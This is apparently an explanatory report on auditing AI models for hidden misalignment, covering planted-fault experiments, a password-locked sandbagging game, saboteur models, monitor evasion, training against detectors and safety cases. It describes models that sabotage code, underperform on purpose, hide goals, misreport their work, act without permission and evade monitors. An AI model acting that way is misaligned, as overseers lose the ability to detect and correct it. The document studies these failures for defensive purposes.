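How the red team planted the fault mattered about as much as the choice of tool. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had weaker training against confession. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confession. On the hardest models, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. A tool tested only on the easiest models would have looked far more useful than it was on the others.

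The agent knew that a fault existed and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right, so these percentages are not quite sensitivities. All 56 models were faulty, so the experiment gives no false-positive rate.

### Evidence that the investigator does not use

Sheshadri and colleagues also judged directly, without an agent, whether each tool's output was informative about the planted fault. Some tools that did well on this measure gave the agent little or no help. The researchers call this difference a tool-to-agent gap and suggest three causes.

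Agents sometimes neglected the tool. In two-thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion without a helper model, the agent never tried it.

A tool could also distract the agent. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with only chat, and in half of the runs with summaries, they used their questions to test ideas taken from the summaries. Models altered to be more honest often admitted to faults they did not have, which led the agent to pursue false leads.

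Even an agent that looked at the right evidence could fail to interpret it. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing in the expected answers. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent responded with generic coding questions and never tested for the cheating. A more capable agent might do better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the need for helper software may shrink as agents improve.

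In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) found a similar loss of evidence in a practice run for Anthropic's pre-release audits. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and included two sound versions. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts. Sam Bowman, who plays a similar role in the real audits, then had two hours to classify the five models and got them all right. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each sound model.

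Petri's reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteur models. Its summaries of individual transcripts almost always described the sabotage correctly, but for the other two models that information was lost when the tool condensed thousands of transcripts into one report. A developer who read only that report would have cleared both models. Bowman found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning or bizarre behaviour.

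Nobody had trained these models to hide what they were doing, and one of them wrote about its "hidden goal" in its reasoning. Bowman's perfect score therefore shows that the audit can catch sabotage by models that do little to hide it. Even for such models, three detections out of three are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true detection rate as low as 37%.

### A game with convincing decoys

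Investigation is much harder when a red team tries to make faultless models look faulty. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game of this kind, which UK AISI ran with partners from Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI. A model sandbags when it hides its abilities during a test, which could lead a developer to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards.

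The red team trained two models to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. With the password, each of these sandbagging models had to score at least ten percentage points higher on at least one test, which showed that it still had the ability. Three other models were sound. The red team could also give any of these five models odd habits that did not affect its scores, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. For comparison, the blue team of three or four people also had a weaker model that they knew was sound.

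In the first phase they had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply linear probes for deception. They classified one of the five models correctly. They wrongly flagged all three sound models as sandbaggers and missed one of the two real ones.

The red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate the answers of an actual weaker model, and the blue team could not reliably distinguish this from real weakness by reading transcripts or changing prompts. Probes did better, detecting deception in one sandbagger across many tests. But the double negatives also triggered them, and the blue team had no good way to decide which detections to trust.

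In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored both sandbaggers to full performance, exposing the one the team had missed. But it sometimes also raised the scores of sound models, which had learned something from the example. The blue team ended with two correct classifications out of five, below the average of 2.5 expected from random guessing.

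Taylor and colleagues say that one blue team and ten models, including those in an easier trial game, are too few to estimate detection rates. But the results do show that methods that mostly work can mostly fail when a red team tries hard to defeat them. Reading transcripts and trying prompts mostly worked in the trial game, where the red team made only a token effort, although one sandbagger went undetected.

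### The model organism that Anthropic's audit missed

Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview describes a test of the auditing process that the company uses in practice. Researchers trained a model to introduce bugs and other flaws into code, but only after it had worked in several sessions that shared an external memory file. The audit did not detect the fault, even though the researchers had not trained the model to deny this behavior or avoid mentioning it.

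Anthropic says its audits detected the misaligned models in all earlier exercises of this kind. That summary is generous, because in one of them an agent missed three of the ten planted behaviours. One of those three was a form of sandbagging on research, which the report treats as relevant to the risks it is assessing.

The missed model organism should not be given too much weight. The researchers chose its behaviour because it would be difficult to find by auditing, so the result is weak evidence of how often the audit would miss an average fault. The model organism also got past only one of several checks. Anthropic's separate monitoring of models in use detected the harmful behaviour, and its training-data screening tools detected the data that had produced it. Its staff also did not, at the time, use models in a way that would have triggered the fault.

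However, the model escaped detection without any training in concealment, under conditions that Anthropic considers plausible in real use. A new tool or way of working inside the company could have created those conditions. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, takes the result as confirmation that a misaligned model could pass every evaluation using fairly simple strategies, if training produced them without anyone noticing. He still agrees with Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview.

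His argument depends on the condition "if training produced them unnoticed", and the screening of training data is some evidence against that. But Anthropic's report acknowledges that a fault can also arise from data that look harmless one example at a time. The monitoring is not a complete safeguard either. A member of METR's staff spent three weeks attacking it, and the best human-designed strategy evaded it almost every time. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview was unlikely to discover such a strategy without being given the details.

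The audit's sensitivity probably depends heavily on the kind of fault, and Anthropic reasons the same way. A model that pursues a bad goal in many situations gives an auditor many chances to notice it, while one that misbehaves only in a rare situation may behave perfectly in every test. The company therefore treats its audits as better evidence against faults that appear in many situations, and relies more on monitoring and trial use inside the company to catch those that appear rarely.

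### What a clean audit is worth

In July 2026 the researcher Alexa Pan proposed the concept of assessment reliability, the probability that an assessment would find evidence of misalignment if it were there. This is sensitivity applied to a whole assessment, including the people who read the results. AuditBench and the saboteur exercise show why that matters. In both, a tool produced the right evidence, but the final verdict did not reflect it.

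Bayes' rule turns this probability into the value of a clean audit. Let π be the probability that the model is misaligned before the audit, s the audit's sensitivity and f its false-positive rate. Then

probability of misalignment after a clean audit = π(1 − s) / [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

Suppose the audit never raises a false alarm, so f is zero, and a regulator initially puts the chance that a model is misaligned at 5%. Out of 1,000 such models, 50 are misaligned. An audit with 60% sensitivity catches 30 of them and passes the other 20, along with all 950 sound models. The chance that a model that passes is misaligned is then 20 in 970, or 2.1%. The table gives this probability for other sensitivities and initial suspicions.

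| Sensitivity | Starting at 5% | Starting at 20% | Starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.0% | 16.7% | 44.4% |
| 60% | 2.1% | 9.1% | 28.6% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 2.4% | 9.1% |

If an audit has a sensitivity of 20%, a clean result barely lowers the suspicion that a model has a fault. If the sensitivity is 90%, a clean result reduces a 5% suspicion about tenfold. Even so, a regulator who starts with a 50% suspicion and gets a clean result from the more sensitive audit is still more worried than one who starts at 5% and commissions no audit.

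False alarms also make a clean result less reassuring. If the audit has a sensitivity of 60% but also flags half of all sound models, the regulator's estimate of the chance that a model is misaligned is 4.0% after a clean result, the same as with a sensitivity of 20% and no false alarms. If the audit flags sound models more often than misaligned ones, as the blue team did in the first phase of the sandbagging game, a clean result should make the regulator more suspicious.

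Repeating an audit helps less when nobody knows its sensitivity. Suppose a sensitivity of 20% and one of 90% seem equally likely. One clean audit then lowers a 5% suspicion of a fault to 2.3%. A second, independent audit of the same kind would lower it to 1.1% if the sensitivity were known to be 55%, the average of the two. But two clean results also make it more likely that the audit is the insensitive kind, so the correct figure is 1.7%. For a fault like the one in Anthropic's missed model organism, repetition might not help at all, because a hundred audits could all miss it if none of them reused a memory file.

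Reviewers have disagreed over what value of s to use. METR (2026) broadly accepted Anthropic's sabotage risk report for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, but disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. METR thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results. It also knew of some minor misaligned behaviour that the assessment had not caught, and inferred that it might have missed more.

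AuditBench shows how widely the value of a clean audit can vary. If its success rates were sensitivities and there were no false alarms, a clean audit would lower a 5% suspicion of a fault to 3.9% for faults like those in its hardest models and to 2.5% for faults like those in its easiest. The best tool on the easiest models succeeded in 86.6% of runs, which would lower the suspicion to 0.7%. A regulator choosing between these figures has to decide which planted faults most resemble the ones that might arise by accident.

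### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

Planted faults may be unusually easy to find because of how researchers plant them. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 model organisms trained on narrow subjects. They ran each model and its original version on the same 10,000 random texts and averaged the difference between their activations over the first five word fragments. Then they added this difference to the trained model's activations while it answered unrelated questions.

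The answers drifted towards whatever the model had been trained on. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model with a planted preference for cats produced the phrase "cozy cat coffee". Compared with investigators that could only chat with the models, an AI investigator with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general subject of the training and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. An ordinary model learns from a vast range of material, so a fault it picks up by accident may leave no such trace. Interpretability tools that succeed on model organisms could therefore do much worse on real models.

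Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting, caused by training examples that all share one subject. Mixing unrelated text into the training mostly removed them, though in some cases the model then learned the planted behaviour less well. They also warn that other artefacts may remain. Changing the training data therefore partly answers the objection, which applies mainly to white-box tools. The objection can't explain the results of the sandbagging game, where the planted faults were hard to find.

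That game illustrates how planted faults can instead be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models didn't need to reason about it in writing. A model that arrived at sandbagging by itself might have to think the decision through, and monitors could read its reasoning. But it might also adapt when testers tried to bring out its abilities, which a password-locked model does not do. Taylor and colleagues leave open which effect would be stronger.

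Researchers can reduce the difference between planted and natural faults by making the training more realistic. In one exercise described in the Mythos Preview report, Anthropic used realistic variants of its normal training process to produce four subtly misaligned versions of Claude Sonnet 4. The automated audit rated all four as less well aligned than the comparison models, and a brief manual review found highly concerning deception in each. This exercise gives better evidence about natural faults than a test on a model trained to love cats. However, the review also found concerning behaviour, to a lesser degree, in all four comparison models, so the auditors were distinguishing bad models from somewhat better ones.

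The most direct evidence comes from faults that nobody planted. After an incident involving Claude Mythos 5 in a cybersecurity evaluation, Anthropic looked for a cause in the model's training and could not identify a single one. It acknowledged that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present." When it released Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low, and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after such incidents.

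We can't calculate a detection rate from one missed fault, because nobody knows how many natural faults the same audits caught or how many remain undiscovered. But the miss is a reason not to assume that a tool that finds planted faults will also find natural ones. Until enough natural faults are known to calculate a rate, Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing each tool on faults planted in many different ways, since nobody knows which way produces faults most like natural ones. A developer following that advice would publish a separate detection rate for each kind of fault. Readers could then use the rate for the kind that worried them most in the Bayes calculation.

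## From finding a fault to removing it

Suppose an audit finds that the medicines assistant quietly favours one manufacturer's drugs. The developer now knows about the fault, but the model still has it. The developer can discard the model and train another, or train this one until the fault no longer shows. The audit's value depends on whether either course produces a sound model. Hubinger considers transparency tools close to indispensable, but concedes in a footnote to *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* that they would not help if they only revealed humanity's chances of success and gave nobody a way to change them.

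### A diagnosis without a cure

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made two claims about this problem in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay on why he expects AI far smarter than people to kill everyone. He wrote that he would accept a powerful system with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, so his objections apply even if nobody expects a guarantee of safety.

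Yudkowsky first claims that knowing a medium-strength system is planning to kill us does not let us build a stronger system that isn't. He imagines DeepMind discovering such a plan and refusing to run the system, and Facebook's AI researchers destroying the world two years later. DeepMind still wouldn't know how to train a safe model, and others could still train a dangerous one. He also expects that a problem suppressed in a weak system may return in a stronger one.

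His second claim is that training against a detector of bad thoughts selects partly for better thoughts and partly for bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Training adjusts a model's weights to improve its score. If the score rises when the detector finds nothing, removing the fault raises it, but any change that leaves the fault in place and makes the detector miss it raises the score just as much.

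Yudkowsky grants that some of the improvement would be real. His essay gives an argument but no measurements, so experiments are needed to find out how much.

### Discarding a model or training against the test

A developer can use a test as a filter, running it on finished models and discarding those that fail, so the results never affect a model's weights. Or the developer can use the test as a training signal, feeding its results into training so that the model learns to pass.

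Suppose 20% of the models a developer trains are faulty, and a test catches 80% of those and never flags a sound model. Out of 1,000 models, 200 are faulty. The test catches 160 of them and passes the other 40, along with all 800 sound models. A developer who discards every failure and retrains independently until a model passes therefore has a 40 in 840 chance, or about 4.8%, of ending up with a faulty one.

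Suppose the developer trains against the test, and this removes no faults but cuts the test's sensitivity to 20%. The test then passes 160 of the 200 faulty models, so 160 of the 960 passing models, or 16.7%, are faulty. That is only slightly below the 20% rate without a test. The results would still look encouraging, because only 4% of models would fail the test, compared with 16% before.

Training can still do better than the filter if it also removes real faults. With sensitivity at 20%, it would have to remove about 71% of the faults to match the filter's 4.8%. The choice between the two methods therefore depends on how many faults training removes and how much it reduces the test's sensitivity.

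A filter is also limited to choosing among models that the developer already knows how to make. If 95% of them were faulty, the same test would pass 190 faulty models for every 50 sound ones, so 79% of the models that passed would be faulty. If all of them were faulty, every pass would be a mistake. Yudkowsky's first claim applies most strongly here, because he doubts that current methods would produce any sound models at the level of ability that worries him.

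The calculation also assumes that each new model is an independent attempt. In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse on alignment tests than its predecessor, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The model was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. The tests filtered out a faulty model before it reached the public. But OpenAI hopes to create later versions by running further reinforcement learning on the same base model (the model as it stood before that stage of training), so those versions would not be fully independent attempts.

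A new attempt might avoid faults that arose during the discarded stage, but it might not avoid those that came from the base model. Suppose that 20% of base models are faulty and that every version trained from a faulty base has the fault. If the developer makes one further attempt whenever a version fails, and the test has the same 80% chance of catching the fault each time, 8.3% of the versions that pass will be faulty. A developer who keeps trying until a version passes will end up with a faulty model 20% of the time, the same as with no test.

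After a model fails a test, developers also usually change the data or the training method before they retrain and test again. The test results are not used in training itself, but over many rounds developers are choosing training methods by their test scores. This can select for faults the test misses, much as training on the results would.

### Tools that stay accurate under training

Yudkowsky's second claim would not apply to what Hubinger calls robust-to-training transparency. *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* illustrates the idea with a model that cares about gold coins. If researchers penalised the model whenever their tool detected this, an ordinary tool might stop detecting it while the model still cared about them. A robust tool would stop detecting it only once the model had stopped caring.

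In 2022 Hubinger described progress towards even the easier kind of robust tool as essentially nonexistent. He thought the best route was to understand each change to a model as training made it, so that researchers could see whether the change had altered the model as intended or had exploited a flaw in the tool. He thought reliable detection without this robustness would be a great improvement, but would not necessarily provide a way to fix the faults it found. He would start to think that solving alignment was within reach once tools could check a whole model and remained reliable when used in training, even if they worked only on models that were not trying to deceive anyone.

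For models that might try to deceive, Hubinger suggests training against a precursor that deception requires and that tools can check more easily, such as planning far ahead. A model that never plans beyond its current task would have less reason to fake good behavior during training for the sake of a later goal. This approach fails if deception can arise without the chosen precursor, and Hubinger notes that a short planning horizon may not rule it out.

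*Deep Deceptiveness* argues that an AI may still come to deceive people even when developers train against every hint of deception they can find. If deception would in fact advance the AI's objectives, an AI that is good at exploiting useful facts may come to exploit this one. It could do so by combining general skills, none of which looks deceptive by itself. Training against the visible signs leaves those skills and the incentive in place. The essay illustrates this with an invented story, so it describes how a repair could fail but gives no evidence of how often repairs do.

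### Trying to train faults away

The largest recent experiment on removing known faults had fairly encouraging results, within limits. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to remove ten faults from small open models. The faults included deception, flattery, invented facts and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them and shared their results for up to 48 hours. Each attempt could use about half an hour of training on one chip.

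The agents tried to raise a model's scores on three to five public benchmarks for the fault. On each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that went from 40% to 91% would have closed 85% of the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent had to improve the model on every benchmark to succeed. A separate check disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematical ability or ability to follow instructions.

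Scores improved for all ten faults. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, while ideas from human researchers closed 20%. That comparison favors the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. The improvement also varied between faults. When Chen and colleagues used flattery to test which parts of their system mattered, the complete system closed only 23% of the gap in one comparison and 29% in another.

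These benchmarks were the training target, so good scores on them could not rule out that the models had merely learned to pass. The agents knew the benchmarks' names and their own scores but never saw the test questions. For each fault, Chen and colleagues also held out another benchmark, which they never mentioned to the agents and whose data the agents' programs could not access. The leading method beat the untrained model on this held-out benchmark for all ten faults.

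The researchers then used the held-out benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to examine further, so it was no longer an independent test of the methods they chose. They therefore tested those methods with Petri, an audit tool they had not used in the selection. In conversations of one, three and five turns, models trained with the chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every combination of fault and conversation length. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

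The gains carried over to different tests, which should not have happened if training had taught the models only to pass particular ones. At least part of the improvement was therefore probably real. When the agents optimised against a single benchmark, the gains did not generalise, so the same procedure can produce a broad or a narrow repair, depending on how varied the tests are.

The ten successes are only a limited test of Yudkowsky's claims. The target models had only about two to seven billion weights and were probably poor at recognising tests, let alone hiding a fault from them. Even a model 4.7 times larger is small. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the repairs survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, and they point out that their agents cannot work on a fault that is new or too rare to have a benchmark. They first published the study as *Automated Researchers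 Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The new title drops "Reliably" and limits the claim to failures that are already well characterised.

They also tried the method on a much stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data and raised the model's Petri score to 65%, close to the released model's 72%. In this trial, however, the agent was trying to raise the Petri score itself, so the 65% is weaker evidence of improvement than a score on a test not used in training. The researchers rejected solutions that made the model more aware of being tested, which removes one possible source of false improvement.

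Other studies have also found that training can reduce faults that developers have measured. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an earlier agent that lowered rates of flattery, political bias and susceptibility to one kind of jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards. Developers can also repair faults found in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's existing tests had missed and that appeared only when staff used a long-running model internally. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new tests and improve the model's alignment, added monitoring, and then restored limited access. Finding the failures helped OpenAI repair the model, though the company also relied on closer supervision.

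When AI agents do the repairs, they can introduce errors that go unnoticed. Chen and colleagues' monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result, but the monitor may have missed other cases. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that even agents that don't intend sabotage could produce convincing research with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then wrongly believe they had fixed a model. The danger is greatest where people have trouble judging the work, which is why Chen and colleagues chose faults that existing tests can score.

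### Keeping some tests out of training

A developer can train against one test and judge the result with another. The table continues the example in which 20% of models start out faulty. In the middle column, the developer judges the trained models with the same test used in training, which now catches only 20% of faulty models. In the last column, the developer uses a test held out of training, which still catches 80%.

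| Share of faults that training removes | Passing models still faulty, judged by the training test | Passing models still faulty, judged by a reserved test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 8.2% | 2.2% |
| 70% | 4.9% | 1.3% |
| 90% | 1.6% | 0.4% |

If the reserved test keeps its sensitivity, training leaves the developer no worse off than a filter alone, even if it removes no faults. The reserved test may lose sensitivity if it relies on the same signs as the training test. It also becomes less independent each time the developer uses its results to choose a method, as happened with Chen and colleagues' held-out benchmark.

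OpenAI tries to train its models against bad actions while keeping their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts or answers, as separate evidence of whether they have improved. On 28 September 2026 it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of early guidelines for reinforcement learning, in which automated graders score what a model does and the scores determine how its weights change. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under the guidelines, the graders should not be able to see the model's step-by-step reasoning but should penalise attempts to exploit the test environment.

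The reason for the rule is close to Yudkowsky's second claim. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* explains that rewarding a model for reasoning that looks aligned could lead it to leave out incriminating thoughts while still misbehaving. OpenAI says its earlier research showed that this can happen, so the concern has some experimental support in existing models, at least for detectors that read what a model writes.

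A policy is not enough to keep a test out of training. OpenAI already had a rule against grading the chain of thought when a new automated check found that graders had seen it in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. The company found no clear loss of monitorability (how reliably a monitor can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions), but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's outside assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agreed with the analysis. So some training against a detector does not necessarily make it noticeably worse. OpenAI still expects monitorability to degrade under enough training pressure, and kept the rule.

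Hiding the reasoning from graders may not protect it completely, because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the actions, and training on one can alter the other. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, and a model needs a safety review before it can move to the next stage. These checks address the sensitivity that remains after training, which decides the outcome in the example above.

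Sensitivity can also fall when nobody trains against the test. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that monitoring becomes harder as models grow more capable. A detection rate measured on one generation of models, even with a reserved test, may therefore overstate the rate for the next. OpenAI has proposed that developers show they have adequate safeguards before their models pass agreed levels of capability, with the criteria for the first level focusing on monitorability.

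## How test results are turned into claims of safety

Suppose the developer of the medicines assistant has trained the fault away, run the tests it kept out of training, and found nothing wrong. A regulator still has to judge how the model will behave in use, and somebody must explain why its behavior in the tests supports that judgment. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power write this reasoning down in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. AI companies have started to do the same.

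### The parts of a safety case

A safety case commonly consists of claims, arguments and evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of something, and evidence as an artefact, such as a set of test results, that establishes facts people can trust. An argument is the rule that connects the evidence to the claim.

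The developer's top claim might be that the assistant is safe enough to answer adults' questions about common medicines through the company's app. Several sub-claims would support it:

- Version 3 of the assistant states a dangerous dose in fewer than 1 in 10,000 answers about doses.
- That rate is no worse than the error rate of the leaflets and websites people would otherwise use.
- The company will notice if the rate rises, and will withdraw the assistant.

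Test results bear directly only on the claim about version 3. If the developer asked 30,000 questions about doses and got no dangerous answer, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. But the claim follows only with the help of premises that are not in the results:

- The questions resemble the ones people will ask.
- Each answer counts as an independent trial.
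- The judge recognised every dangerous dose.
- The model behaves the same way when it does not suspect a test.
- The company will release the version it tested, with the same instructions and filters.

A defeater is a fact or doubt that would undermine the argument. Some defeaters contradict the claim itself. For example, hospital records might show a dangerous dose in 1 of every 2,000 answers. Others undermine the step from evidence to claim. If the judge misses half of all dangerous doses, the 30,000 clean answers support an upper bound of only 1 in 5,000. The true rate may still be below 1 in 10,000, but the developer can no longer infer that from this test.

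Doubts about premises also add up. If each of the five premises has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is about 23% if they fail independently, and could be as high as 25% if they don't. Adding more test questions would not reduce this chance. The developer can answer a defeater with further evidence, narrow the claim, or state how much risk remains and why it is acceptable.

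Safety cases in older industries assume a fixed design built to a specification, so the argument mostly holds until someone changes the design. AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. They often have no agreed right answer to score against, so they argue by comparison, for instance that a system is no worse than what people use now. A company may also build its product on another company's model, which can change without notice. If that happened to the medicines assistant, the premise about the tested version would immediately become false.

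### DeepMind's argument from inability

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that the model lacked the abilities needed to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. This argument did not require DeepMind to show that the model had no bad goals.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* sets out the steps. Let H mean that the model can cause severe harm, S that it matches the most skilled humans at stealth, and A that it has basic situational awareness. Then

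H → (S and A)

not S, or not A

therefore not H

The argument is valid, so its soundness depends on its two premises. The necessity premise is that an AI needs both stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm. DeepMind supported it by citing earlier writing on deceptive AI and by comparing AI to employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill. The inability premise is that the model lacks at least one of the two abilities. DeepMind supported it with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

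The inability premise is true if the model lacks either ability. If DeepMind thought there was a 10% chance that the model had each one, and those chances were independent, the chance that it had both would be 1%. But if the necessity premise is false, poor scores on both sets of tests do not show that the model is harmless.

### What the external reviewers found

Six reviewers spent about a day a week for three months on DeepMind's safety case. They first read it separately, to avoid influencing one another, and then mapped ways the model could cause harm, listed defeaters (reasons the argument might fail), weighed the evidence and wrote counter-cases. They set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, because a company that writes its own safety case tends to look for evidence that supports it. The counter-cases therefore challenge DeepMind's argument but do not try to show that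 severe harm would occur. The reviewers praised DeepMind for making its reasoning and tests public.

The reviewers' simplest objection concerns wording. The top claim in DeepMind's diagram is that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned. But the text covers only harm through scheming, and the abstract's wording is "almost certainly incapable". DeepMind did not define severe harm for the case, so the reviewers defined it themselves as losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in one incident. DeepMind also did not say whether "internal deployment" meant use by its own staff or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

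The reviewers cite two cases against the necessity premise. In 2024, one faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after deploying faulty code. Neither required stealth. However, both were accidents, and Knight Capital's loss falls well short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. The cases refute the broad claim in the diagram more clearly than the narrower one about scheming, since a saboteur would have to make a harmful change look innocent. But they show that a single accepted change can be enough to cause major damage, which makes it doubtful that the saboteur would need the stealth of the most skilled humans.

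The model might also not need situational awareness if people supplied the information it lacked. For example, an engineer could give a coding agent passwords and a description of the network, so that it would not have to work out where it was.

The review's three counter-cases develop these objections. In one, the reviewers argue that the test results cannot support the premise that the model lacks the ability. Nine of the eleven awareness tests check whether the model notices that it must change a configuration file to finish a task, so the reviewers count the eleven as about three distinct tests. If each independent test halved the odds that the model had the ability, eleven tests would cut those odds about 2,000-fold, while three would cut them only eightfold.

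Two of the five stealth tests gave useful evidence of safety. One asked the model to cover its tracks, and the other asked it to evade a monitor. Two other tests gave weak evidence against safety. In one of those, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time. The reviewers concluded that the tests moderately support the claim that the model lacks the behaviours tested, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks the abilities that would matter in deployment. They gave these ratings in words because numbers would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped.

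The review's most general finding, also in this counter-case, is that behavioural tests of a black-box model cannot by themselves provide enough assurance for a high-stakes decision. Systems that can cause severe harm typically have to meet failure probabilities of around one in a billion, and the reviewers say that no known method demonstrates this by black-box testing alone. They carry this judgement over from other industries, and the work they cite for it is partly by one of them, Robin Bloomfield. But it agrees with what Butler and Finelli, and Littlewood and Strigini, found for aircraft software. The finding applies only where the stakes are high. A developer who needs to show a rate of 1 in 10,000 for a moderate harm can still rely largely on testing, if the premises hold.

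Another objection is to the comparison with employees. An AI can act faster than a person and produce more work than people can review, and many copies can make the same mistake at once. Reviewers get tired and come to trust automated output. If AI systems also help write the monitoring software, a misaligned model could tamper with the oversight that the argument relies on.

The remaining objection is that no set of test scores is enough without assurance about the company. Outsiders need to know that the tested version is the one in use, that nobody, including the model, has interfered with the test software, and that commercial pressure cannot override a safety decision. Aviation, nuclear and medical regulators expect this kind of evidence as well as product tests.

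DeepMind clarified its top claim before the review and had a chance to comment on a draft. It had already noted ten of the 20 defeaters the reviewers list, including the possibilities that its tests were too specific and that the model had underperformed on purpose. It still expected the case to hold in the near future, but did not say how large the remaining risks were or why they were acceptable.

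The main disagreement is therefore about what an argument with known gaps can be used for. The reviewers judged the case as support for a deployment decision, though they could not establish that DeepMind had used it for one. Such support would have to answer its own defeaters (the objections that would undermine it), whereas a research sketch only has to show how such an argument might go.

Inability arguments also expire. DeepMind's argument covered the model's immediate successors for four months, but it included no measurable sign that would show it no longer held. Developers keep adding the abilities that the argument assumes a model lacks, because planning and understanding context make a model more useful.

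### Results published without an argument

The reviewers could criticize DeepMind's reasoning because DeepMind had written it down. In 2025, leading companies often published test scores and a conclusion about safety with little or no explanation of how the scores supported it.

OpenAI reported that its model o3 matched or beat human experts on most of a set of biology tests, and that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. It did not explain why those scores put o3 below its danger threshold. DeepMind published results from six multiple-choice tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro's knowledge of dangerous weapons without comparing them to human performance. Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its thresholds of concern for biological weapons, but mostly did not explain what the thresholds meant.

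These reports had the evidence and the claim of a safety case, but not the argument connecting them. A reader could not tell which result the conclusion depended on or what score would have reversed it. This matters more when small choices in the test change the score. DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, then recalculated it as about 0.72 after allowing the model several attempts. If the company had said in advance what score would be dangerous, and over how many attempts, readers could have judged whether the change mattered.

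Stating the argument takes a company much less work than running better tests. It also makes the company easier to prove wrong, which may be one reason so few companies did it.

### Anthropic's argument for Mythos Preview

Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview lays out a safety argument that does not rely on the model being unable to cause harm. Staff already used the model extensively as an autonomous agent, and Anthropic accepts that the model had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions the report considers. These include doing deliberately poor safety research, hiding backdoors in code, corrupting the training data of later models, and copying itself outside the company.

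For any of them to cause harm, the model must attempt the action and the attempt must succeed:

risk = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt)

Anthropic assesses the two factors separately, using evidence about the model's alignment to judge whether it would try and evidence about monitoring and security to judge whether it would get away with it. The company says its sources of evidence are "often independent", but tests of the model's ability to act covertly feed into both assessments. If those tests underestimated that ability, Anthropic would place too much trust in both its alignment results and its monitoring.

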